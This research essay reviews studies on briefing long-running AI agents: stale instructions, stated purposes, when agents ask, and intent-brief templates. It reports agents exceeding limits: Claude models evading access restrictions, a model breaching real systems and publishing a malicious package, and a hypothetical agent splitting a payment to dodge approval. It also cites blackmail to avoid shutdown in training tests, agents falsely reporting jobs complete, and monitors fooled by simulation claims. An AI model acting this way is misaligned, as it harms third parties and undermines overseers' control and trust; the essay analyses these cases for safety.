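Agents' scores depend a great deal on how the software manages their memory. Chao and colleagues built a system that decides, whenever new information arrives, which old memories it invalidates. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. In *TRACE* (2026), a Gemini model's score on 64 of the indirect scenarios ranged from 8% to 91% depending on how its memory was managed. A low score on this benchmark can therefore result as much from poor memory management as from poor judgment.

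### Newer models

None of these studies covers the most capable models available in December 2026. The strongest model in the AGNI tests was GPT-5.5, and Xu and colleagues used six models, none of them from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The agents that ignored ready-made solutions ran on GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A, and newer models now outperform all of them.

In October, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents faced a series of cases in settings such as healthcare or finance, and for each they chose one of four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determined the best response, and the agents could run trial cases to discover it. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One factor stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third began to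 have the opposite effect. The old responses were still possible but earned less, so the staleness again produced no error message.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. For accuracy in identifying what had changed, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 out of 100 and GPT-6 Sol 48. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score of the eight models by about 6 points, but it made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol, which seems to have lost most of its marks by never fully learning the rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran more trial cases than Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Sol, yet it was worse at identifying the change and scored only 53.

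## Does telling an agent to look past its instructions make it more robust?

An agent that notices a problem still has to decide how closely to follow its instructions. Whoever briefs it can influence that decision, for example by telling it that the instructions are only evidence of what the job requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* with TiGanEval, a benchmark that applies the idea behind inverse reward design to language-model agents. Agents that treated their instructions as evidence did much better than agents that followed them literally, but far worse than agents with complete instructions.

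### A payment that had already gone through

In Liu and colleagues' main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", which is sensible if a timeout means the payment failed. But the shop's logs show that the payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so adding the retry as requested will charge many customers twice. An agent that reads the logs can make the module check for an earlier payment first, so that it charges each order only once.

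Asking the owner would not have helped much, because the owner didn't know about the lost replies either. In most earlier tests of vague instructions, the user has the missing information and the agent only has to ask for it. In TiGanEval, the agent can instead find it in the project's files and records or by running experiments.

Such gaps seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and in 56 of them the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that came up later from what it had already seen.

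### Three versions of the same job

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each has five requirements that a program can check, and the usual instruction states none of them, one or at most two. Some instructions also contain a mistaken idea about how to do the job. Liu and colleagues ran each task in three ways:

- *Literal*: the agent gets the incomplete instruction and must treat it as the whole specification, inferring nothing further.
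- *Evidence*: the agent gets the same instruction, but also learns that the owner's messages are "evidence about the project, not a specification" and that the owner may be wrong about causes.
- *Full*: the agent gets the same advice as in the evidence version, and the instruction states all five requirements.

In the first two versions, the agent could submit its work up to four times. After each failure, another model playing the owner described a problem that someone using the work would have seen, such as a customer charged twice. The table gives averages for the eight frontier models tested.

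| Version | Requirements met | Tasks with all five met |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, first submission | 36% | 7% |
| Literal, after four submissions | 56% | 22% |
| Evidence, first submission | 57% | 15% |
| Evidence, after four submissions | 71% | 43% |
| Full, single submission | 92% | 74% |

Treating the instruction as evidence raised first-submission scores by 15.7 points (GPT-5.6-Luna) to 34.1 points (Kimi-K3). On average, agents that did this met about as many requirements on their first attempt as agents that followed the instruction literally did after three rounds of complaints. That is a large benefit when an agent works overnight and nobody is there to complain.

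Yet most of the work still failed, and each model completed between 53 and 67 percentage points fewer tasks on its first submission than with the full specification. Inference closed 38% of the average gap between the literal and full conditions in requirements met, but only 13% of the gap in completed tasks. For example, a retry module that meets four out of five requirements scores 80% on the first measure but may still charge people twice. A user who knows a requirement should therefore write it down, even if the agent is good at working out what people want.

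The gain over literal execution probably overstates what a user would get by adding a similar line to an ordinary brief. Liu and colleagues designed the literal version as a control, and its prompt includes a rule few users would write: "Broader motivation does not authorize additional work to make the whole project successful." With an ordinary brief, an agent would probably do some of this inference unasked, but no version of the test measured how much.

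The size of the loss also depends on how much the designers left out. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) warns against tasks that are hard only because the instruction withholds a fact, and argues that if supplying the fact makes a task easy, the task was testing for the fact. Many TiGanEval tasks become easy with full instructions. Liu and colleagues can reply that human reviewers checked that an agent could infer every missing requirement from the project, and that finding these requirements is the skill they wanted to measure. This seems a fair defence of the test, but the 53 to 67 points don't estimate what ordinary users lose.

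### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs in which the agent was supposed to treat the instruction as evidence, and assigned each failure one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a rule of its own instead of the one the project documented | 25 |
| The agent ran a check that showed the problem, but never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the case the owner reported, but not the rule behind it | 11 |
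| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the check that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| The agent's repair broke a requirement it had already met | 4 |
| The agent got stuck, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The first five causes, covering 72 runs, are all ways of mishandling evidence. Only ten failures came from trusting the owner too much, while 25 came from the agent relying too much on an idea of its own. So telling an agent to look past its instructions can replace excessive trust in the owner with excessive trust in its own ideas. Most of the runs in which the agent got stuck involved small models, which could hardly do the tasks even with full instructions.

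The agents also learned little from complaints beyond the specific failures reported. After the first submission, the frontier models fixed 37–59% of newly reported failures on their next attempt, but they met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner complained about them. In one task, the owner reports that a program finished reading some data without releasing its network connection. The underlying requirement is to release the connection exactly once, whether the transfer finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent that repairs and tests only the reported case will treat the work as finished.

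Incomplete instructions lowered scores more on research tasks than on software tasks. The frontier models' first-submission scores were 56–81% of their full-specification scores on software and 30–66% on research. A faulty program often prints an error when the agent runs it, but using the wrong range of measurements in a study usually produces no error, so the agent has to find the rule by reading the records.

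A separate planning phase did not help. Three models had to investigate and write a plan before they could edit anything. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 2 of the 64 tasks with or without this phase, while Kimi-K3 dropped from 14 to 11 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 16 to 14. Those drops are small, but both models' average share of requirements met also fell by more than 11 points. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then faithfully carried out a plan that covered only part of the job, which was in effect a detailed order with the same gaps as the owner's.

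### The purpose was already in the instruction

TiGanEval did not test whether a statement of purpose helps. In one task, an owner named Marek asks for a program that checks every night whether a company's computer services still have their approved settings. He says he wants a record he can audit, a morning list for the duty operator and one compliance figure for his Monday review. This fairly describes the purpose and end state, and agents in both the literal and evidence versions received it.

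When GPT-5.6-Luna followed the message literally, it met none of the five requirements in four submissions. When it treated the same message as evidence, it met one on its first attempt and all five by its fourth. Like the USAID staff in South Africa, the agent following the message literally knew the purpose but had no authority to act on it. The experiment therefore varied the agent's freedom to act on a purpose it had throughout.

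GPT-5.6-Sol knew Marek's purpose and was free to use it, but still met only two requirements on its first attempt and never improved. One requirement it missed was that deleting an approved list of settings should also delete the records that depended on it. No one could work out exactly what to delete just from knowing that Marek wanted a good Monday figure. The agent had to study the records of past runs.

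The instructions were also incomplete or mistaken from the start, rather than stale. The request in the payment example would be stale if timeouts had meant failed payments when the owner wrote it, and the payment company had changed its system the next day. An agent might discover the change from the same logs, but only if it read them after the change. Agents that have already read a fact often don't check it again, so the scores may not carry over to stale instructions.

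### What AI companies advise

Both Anthropic and OpenAI recommend telling models more than the task itself. In a section headed "Give the reason, not only the request", Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests stating the larger task, whom it is for and what the result will enable them to do, especially when a long-running agent draws on several streams of work. Anthropic writes that the model tends to perform better this way, but gives no figures.

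According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the bare instruction "NEVER use ellipses" becomes more effective when the user adds that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. If the user later decides to print the text instead, an agent that knows this reason can also work out that ellipses are now harmless. Anthropic doesn't mention this second benefit, but it is the one that matters for stale instructions.

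OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. It warns that instructions written for older models often prescribe too much of the process, which can make answers "overly mechanical". OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at inferring a user's underlying goal, so users often needn't prescribe every step. They should still supply background, firm limits, criteria for success and the points at which the model needs approval.

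TiGanEval supports that last piece of advice. When models had to treat instructions as evidence, the three GPT-5.6 models scored 42–51% on their first submissions, the lowest of the eight frontier models. OpenAI was comparing GPT-5.6 with its own earlier models, so this result does not contradict OpenAI.

The companies see many customers use their models, so their advice deserves some weight, but they seldom publish the comparisons behind it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* does report one test, though without numbers. Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code that nobody asked it to touch. Telling it to report such problems instead substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in task success. So firm limits on what an agent may change need not make it worse at its job.

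### Training models on reasons

Anthropic also explains its reasons when it trains models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to describe how the model should behave. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour to use good judgment in new situations.

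In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, partly because people can follow a rule rigidly where it no longer serves its goal. But it keeps clear rules where errors would be very serious, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. The U.S. Army gives similar reasons for keeping tight control of some operations. These reasons explain the design decision but don't show that it works.

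In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from behaving badly in invented dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Initially, it did something seriously wrong in 22% of test runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also tended to explain the AI's choice in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

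The reasons also carried over to situations unlike those in the training examples. In another set of examples, the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical problem but never had to make the choice itself. Training on this set reduced bad behaviour to about 1%, as much as training on a set of dilemmas 28 times larger. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

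These results suggest that a model learns more from reasons than from correct actions alone, although the explained examples may have been better in other ways too. The researchers produced those examples by giving the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. A single sentence of purpose in a brief may not have the same effect as thousands of training examples. The training is more like what Shattuck called imparting presence. The training also concerned ethics, and a model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may be no better at noticing that a meeting has moved.

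### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have compared briefs that state only the task, only the purpose, or both, when the situation changes partway through the work. In the nearest experiments, users change their minds during a conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping an explicit record of what the user currently wants raised average scores from 0.367 to 0.467. Even with a perfect record, agents scored lower than when they received the final request in one message. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found large drops in performance when requests changed. But in these experiments the user announces the change, so the agent has a newer instruction to follow and doesn't have to judge for itself that the old one is stale.

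A direct trial could use everyday office jobs. Suppose an agent with access to email and a booking site has to arrange travel for six people. Researchers could give it one of four briefs:

| Brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Task only | "Book six seats on the 07:30 to Leeds on Thursday." |
| Task and background | The same, plus "We have an account with the rail company." |
| Purpose only | "Get the six of us to Thursday's client meeting on time." |
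| Task and purpose | "Book six seats on the 07:30 to Leeds on Thursday, so that we get to the client meeting on time." |

The second brief controls for the possibility that any extra sentence might make an agent more careful. TiGanEval also suggests writing two versions of each brief that includes the task, one of which adds that the agent may depart from the task if it no longer makes sense. Without both versions, nobody could separate the effect of knowing the purpose from the effect of having permission to act on it.

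After the agent has looked up the trains but before it pays, one of five things happens:

| Event | Best response |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Book the 07:30 |
| The client moves the meeting to another room in the same building | Book the 07:30 |
| The rail company cancels the 07:30 | Find another way to arrive on time |
| The client moves the meeting to Manchester, and the 07:30 to Leeds still runs | Book travel to Manchester |
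| The client cancels the meeting | Book nothing and tell the user |

The move to Manchester is the most important case, because the agent can carry out its task perfectly and still send six people to the wrong city. The change of room tests whether knowing the purpose makes an agent overreact to news that doesn't matter. In the last case, both the instruction and its purpose have expired.

The researchers should record whether the six people could reach the right place on time and how often the agent departed from an instruction that was still sound. They should also record whether the agent opened the client's email, whether it asked the user, and what it spent. In some runs they should give the agent the news directly, as Kadu and colleagues did with the clinic's location. If the agent still books Leeds in those runs, it failed to use information it had.

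Both kinds of error matter because a brief could reduce one and increase the other. Suppose adding the purpose raises the share of stale instructions that an agent handles correctly from 40% to 60%, but also raises needless departures from 5% to 10%. With the coordination cost used in the earlier threshold calculation, adding the purpose is better only if more than about 22% of instructions go stale. If 10% do, the user would do better to leave it out.

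Needless departures are rare, so measuring them takes many runs. Each brief needs about 170 runs with stale instructions to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 65%. The same chance of detecting a rise in needless departures from 5% to 10% requires about 430 runs per brief with sound instructions. Those runs should cover many different jobs, because a hundred attempts at the same booking would mostly show how agents handle that booking.

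Bercovich's advice on benchmarks would help here too. The marking program should check only the outcome, and accept a coach or a shared car if everyone arrives on time. The researchers should also try each changed job with an agent that knows exactly what has happened and what to do about it. If that agent fails, the problem may be the job or the marking rather than the brief.

The trial could also include a method from *Use and Disuse* (2026), in which an agent keeps a nested list of its purposes, each with a reason and a completion condition. If an attempt fails, the agent keeps the purpose on the list and adds the recovery beneath it. Some runs should be long enough to trigger context compaction, so the researchers can check whether a purpose lasts longer in this list than in a sentence at the top of the brief.

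## When does a stated purpose lead an agent past its limits, and when should it ask?

Telling an agent why a job matters may lead it to depart from a sound instruction, which the train-booking trial would measure. More seriously, it may lead the agent to go past a limit that somebody set deliberately.

Suppose the rail company cancels the 07:30 to Leeds, and the only other way to arrive on time is a minibus costing £480. The firm's payment system rejects anything over £300 unless a manager approves it. An agent that knows only "book six seats on the 07:30" can't carry out the instruction and will probably report back. An agent that knows the six travellers must reach the client's meeting has a reason to keep going, and might pay for the minibus in two instalments of £240, which would get everyone there on time but bypass the firm's spending control.

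### Obstacles and limits look alike

An agent may be unable to tell an accidental obstacle from a deliberate limit. When Singh and colleagues broke the approach an agent usually took, for example by blocking a folder, the agent succeeded by finding another way. But in a real office, someone may have locked that folder to stop anyone changing the accounts during an audit, and the agent could get the same error message.

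Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of real cases in which Claude went too far. In two of them, Claude got around a restriction, either by reaching data that required a fee or an access token or by evading limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

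These examples show that a model may treat a restriction as something to get round. Anthropic noticed them rather than finding them through an experiment, so they can't establish that a statement of purpose causes such behaviour.

### What the cybersecurity tests show

More serious cases came from tests of how well Claude models can attack computer systems. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents involving seven test runs. The testers gave each model a fictional scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. They told each model it had no internet access, but had connected it by mistake, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

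Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name.

Nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. "You have no internet access" describes a situation but doesn't forbid anything, so once it proved false, it no longer limited the models. An instruction such as "Attack only the machines in this exercise" would still have applied. The statement about internet access was wrong from the start, so it was not a stale instruction.

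It is less clear that a stated limit would have been enough. Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. But clearer evidence that it was on the real internet had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until that evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so these rates may not predict what the models would do to real systems.

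In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

All these models were following instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic therefore thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

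The September assessment attributes the models' behaviour to their tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Their task was narrow, to retrieve a secret, and a wider purpose might even have restrained them. A model that knew the exercise existed to measure its skill safely could have worked out that breaking into a real company didn't serve that aim. But Anthropic's experiments didn't test this, because they varied the evidence about whether the target was real or authorised, not the purpose of the exercise.

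### The right result, but a broken instruction

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on ordinary office tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. About half of the 396 tasks came with extra instructions about how to work, such as checking something before acting. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at those tasks, the agent achieved the right outcome but broke one of these instructions.

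That is a share of failures, not of all attempts. It is also high partly because the researchers took tasks that a strong model could already do and added instructions intended to make it fail. The agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of their answers, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. A wrongly formatted message would bother most people less than an unauthorised payment.

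DeepSeek V4 Flash broke instructions most often in all nine categories, but no model was best in every category. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall success rate and failed only 1.1% of checks on when to ask or make assumptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 1.8% of checks on the order of actions. GLM 5.2 had the lowest failure rate on procedures but still failed 10.0% of those checks.

Users may care that an agent exceeded its limits even when its work is good. *Babysitting AI Agents* cites a study in which users often felt regret after an agent exceeded its authority, even though the task had succeeded.

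### Do limits bind agents as they bind officers?

An army officer would say that this objection misunderstands the doctrine. A commander's intent limits initiative as well as permitting it, so an agent that splits a payment to avoid a manager's approval isn't exercising disciplined initiative. The officer would be right, but limits help only if the subordinate respects them. Steinmetz, for example, knew which roads Moltke had reserved for another army and used them anyway.

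None of the military studies described earlier measured how often officers break explicit limits, so there is no rate to compare with the agents'. But officers have an added reason to respect limits because they expect to be held accountable for breaking them. They also don't forget limits through context compaction, as agents can.

An agent may need to know the reason for a limit as well as the reason for the task. If the brief explains why the meeting matters but not why the £300 rule exists, the agent has an argument for getting round the rule and none for obeying it. If the brief adds that an employee once stole from the firm by splitting invoices, the agent can recognise two payments of £240 as what the rule is meant to prevent.

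Knowing the reason for a limit also helps an agent notice when the limit may be out of date. The ban on ellipses, for example, mattered only while a machine read the text aloud. But an agent that thinks a limit has expired should ask whether it still applies, not decide for itself.

The evidence that reasons make limits more effective is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons helped in training, and Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation, but neither result comes from testing a reason attached to a limit in a brief. A reason can also give the agent grounds to exempt itself from the limit. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and a rule against harming real companies seems irrelevant to an agent that has decided none are present. Where a wrong exception would have serious consequences, the user should tell the agent not to decide on exceptions itself.

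### Limits that don't depend on wording

It is safer to enforce the most serious limits by restricting what the agent can do. A restriction still works if the agent forgets the rule or reasons its way past it. Summer Yue's agent could not have deleted emails when it lost her instruction if it had been allowed to label them but not delete them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the testers had cut the machines off from the internet as intended.

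Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another kind of barrier, a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checks that rely on the agent's own account are weaker. When Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its argument that everything was simulated.

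Permissions can also fail. Someone has to set them up correctly, and in the four incidents no one did. They may also block one route and leave another open. An agent can get around a cap on each payment by making two smaller payments, but it can't get around a cap on the total cost of the trip that way. Many limits, such as not annoying the client, are too vague for software to enforce, so they have to stay in the brief.

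### Do agents know when to ask?

The agent booking the minibus could have asked the manager for approval. Agents often don't ask even when they need to. In one set of MultiVerse tasks, the agent needed information that only the user had, and it had instructions to ask for anything it couldn't find. In 29.5% of attempts, it finished without getting any reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied.

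Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted the user in 47.7% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 96.2%. But an agent can contact the user without asking a useful question. In a sample of 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, 22 requested the missing information. The other eight included messages in which the agent guessed and reported the job complete.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this judgement more strictly. They created three to five gaps in each software or database task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. A database question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

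| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

The two GPT models asked about fewer than 30% of the gaps and usually carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks, but sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

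The test is harsh because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers excluded gaps it could fill by guessing or searching. The drop is therefore larger than most users would see. The tested models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, whose record in MultiVerse suggests newer models may be more willing to ask.

An agent can ask so many questions that the user might as well do the job. Trinh and colleagues therefore scored agents on both the share of gaps they asked about and the share of their questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks fifty questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

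A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, became better at asking and completed more tasks after training that rewarded relevant questions and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so knowing when to ask seems to be partly a general skill.

### When does a question still pay?

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how long an answer remains useful. They removed information from a task, then supplied it after the agent had done a set fraction of the expected work. The agent didn't have to ask, so the experiment measured only the value of the answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing information concerned the goal.

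| When the agent received the information | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 83 |
| After 10% of the work | 78 | 86 |
| After 30% | 50 | 81 |
| After 50% | 44 | 67 |
| After 70% | 39 | 81 |
| After 90% | 39 | 71 |
| Never | 40 | 46 |

On MCP-Atlas, a set of short jobs using online tools, the information had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, it was still useful near the end. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that asking after the halfway point is worse than never asking. The two benchmarks may differ because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can recover from choosing the wrong tools in a job of only 6 to 20 actions. Each column is based on only about 20 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

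The software result is encouraging for stale instructions, because an agent can't ask at the start about a train that the rail company hasn't yet cancelled. It can ask only once it notices the change, which may be late in the job.

An agent with incomplete instructions can't ask about everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also access the database. An agent should therefore explore first without changing anything, then ask before it commits itself.

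The agents in Gulati and colleagues' study didn't manage this. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often didn't guarantee success, since Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 3%.

### Acting, asking or stopping

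The choice depends on how easily someone could undo a mistake, how likely the agent is to be right, and how much a delay would cost. Suppose finishing the job is worth V, a mistake costs L, waiting for an answer costs w, and the agent's chance of being right is r. If the user always answers in time and correctly, then:

> Acting = rV − (1 − r)L
>
> Asking = V − w
>
> Stopping = 0

For example, let V be £100, w be £20 and r be 90%:

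| Cost of a mistake | Acting | Asking | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10, because it is easy to undo | £89 | £80 | £0 |
| £1,000, because nobody can undo it | −£10 | £80 | £0 |

The agent should act in the first case and ask in the second, or stop if nobody can answer. To justify acting without asking, it would need to be at least 82% sure when a mistake is easy to undo, and at least 98% sure when it isn't.

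An agent can't reliably make this calculation by itself, because it may be confidently wrong, as Mythos 5 may have been about its simulation. A user can approximate the calculation with a simple rule:

- If the step is easy to undo and the evidence for it is good, the agent acts and reports what it did.
- If the step is hard to undo or the evidence is weak, the agent asks. While waiting, it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.
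- If the step is hard to undo and no answer comes in time, the agent stops and explains why.
- If the step would cross a limit that someone has set, the agent asks or stops, however confident it is.

This rule is more cautious than the Army's bias toward action, because most office work can wait. When waiting does serious harm, such as when faulty software is charging customers twice every minute, the agent should take the smallest step that limits the damage and is easy to reverse. It might pause the payments if it has permission, and then ask.

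The agent must also be able to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In the Leeds case, the agent should ask the manager to approve the £480. It should also reserve the minibus without paying, if the hire firm allows that. If the manager hasn't replied by the time the hire firm closes, the agent should not pay, and should tell the six travellers that the minibus hasn't been paid for. They can still phone the client.

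## What should an intent brief for a long-running agent contain?

The user in the Leeds case could have settled most of these questions with a fuller brief. No one appears to have tested a complete intent brief on agents, but two templates for briefing people are a good starting point.

### Two templates for briefing people

Gary Klein, the psychologist who collected officers' statements of intent, asked what someone needs to know to understand what another person wants. His answer, in the book *Sources of Power* (1998), was seven kinds of information, which Batista (2008) lists in *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)*:

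1. The purpose of the task, meaning the higher-level goals
2. The objective, an image of the desired result
3. What to do, in what order
4. Why the leader chose this plan
5. Important choices the person may face along the way
6. "Anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid
7. Constraints and other considerations

A leader doesn't need to fill in every item. Klein left out timetables and budgets because they tend to shift in chaotic conditions, and people who cling to them stop adapting. An agent probably needs a deadline, but the brief should explain it. "We leave the old host on Friday" is more useful than "finish by Wednesday" because the agent can tell what happens if it is late.

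The other template comes from Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who studied two American wildfires that killed firefighters. At Mann Gulch in 1949, the foreman ordered his crew to drop their tools and then to step into a fire he had lit as a refuge, without explaining why. At South Canyon in 1994, the outgoing commander handed over by radio after his crew had left the fire. He assumed that the smokejumpers' leader would inspect it from the air before jumping, and so needed no further guidance. Almost nobody at either fire, Weick argues in *South Canyon Revisited*, heard a leader cover five things:

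- *Situation*: what the leader thinks the crew faces
- *Task*: what the leader thinks they should do
- *Intent*: why
- *Concerns*: what they should keep an eye on
- *Calibration*: "Now, talk to me"

According to the consultancy Anecdote, Klein later turned these five lines into the acronym STICC. Klein credited Weick with the lines, but Batista couldn't find them in the chapter Klein cited, and Weick later credited Klein. Weick used them in his South Canyon talk in 1995, three years before Klein's book, so Klein was probably right to credit Weick but cited the wrong publication.

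The line about concerns is the most useful one for stale instructions, because it directs people's attention to what might change.

*The Association Between Sensemaking During Physician Team Rounds and Hospitalized Patients' Outcomes*, by Leykum, Chesser and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a test of Weick's briefing. The researchers recorded 11 hospital teams and scored four of each team's discussions for the briefing's five elements. Patients of the five teams that scored at least 15 out of 20 averaged 4.6 days in hospital and 0.2 complications, compared with 5.7 days and 0.5 complications for the other teams' patients. Across all 11 teams, about 39 of the 44 discussions covered the situation, 17 covered concerns and only 12 covered calibration.

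This is weak evidence that the briefing itself helps. The same five teams were the only ones that discussed what order to see patients in, so they may just have been better organised. The lower-scoring teams' patients also seem to have been sicker to begin with.

An earlier paper, Leykum, Lanham and colleagues' *Improving outcomes of hospitalized patients* (2014), described a plan to teach the briefing to eight teams. Under the plan, doctors would add "if-then" statements for colleagues covering their patients at night, who are in much the same position as an agent working while its user sleeps. The researchers expected the trial to be too small for statistically significant results, and the paper reports none.

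Klein's list appears to have been tested even less. Neither template asks the leader to rank the goals, although Winner and colleagues found that stating such priorities helped subordinates when missions changed.

### A brief for moving a database

Suppose a company is moving its customer database to a new hosting provider. Priya, who runs its computer systems, asks an agent to do the work from Monday to Wednesday and then delete the old copy. On Tuesday a customer sues, and the company's lawyers issue a legal hold, an order to preserve records that may be evidence. The hold covers the old copy, so Priya's instruction to delete it, which was right on Monday, is now stale. The lawyers post the hold on an internal page that the agent can read, but nobody tells the agent.

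A task-only brief might read:

> Copy the customer database to the new host, switch the website over by Wednesday evening, then delete the old copy.

A purpose-only brief might read:

> We're leaving our old host on Friday. By then, customers should be able to use their accounts as normal, and we shouldn't be paying to keep their data in two places.

The brief below draws on both templates and on the military statement of purpose, key tasks and end state. "Doctrine" in the last column means the U.S. Army asks commanders for something similar, which doesn't show that it works for agents.

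| Part | What Priya writes | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We're leaving the old host on Friday because it is expensive and poorly maintained. Keeping every record matters more than the deadline, and the deadline matters more than cost. | Doctrine; an experiment with people supports the ranking |
| End state | Every customer account works from the new host, record counts match, and we keep no copy we don't need. | Doctrine; an experiment with agents |
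| Tasks and reasons | Copy the data. Switch the website over at night, when few customers use it. Then delete the old copy, so that personal data doesn't sit on a neglected server. | Doctrine |
| Limits | Don't alter customer records or give anyone new access to them. | Doctrine; indirect experiments with agents |
| Assumptions | The new host can handle our traffic. Nobody needs the old copy after the switch. | Judgement |
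| Signs that an assumption has failed | A program still reads the old copy, or the lawyers or auditors want records kept. Check the legal notices page immediately before deleting anything. | Judgement; experiments with agents support the check |
| Reserved decisions | Ask me before deleting the old copy or spending money. If I don't answer, don't do it. | Doctrine |
| Reports | Report after each task, and at once if an assumption fails. If waiting for me would do harm, contact the duty manager. | Doctrine |
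| Expiry | This brief ends at noon on Friday, or sooner if anyone cancels the move. | Judgement |

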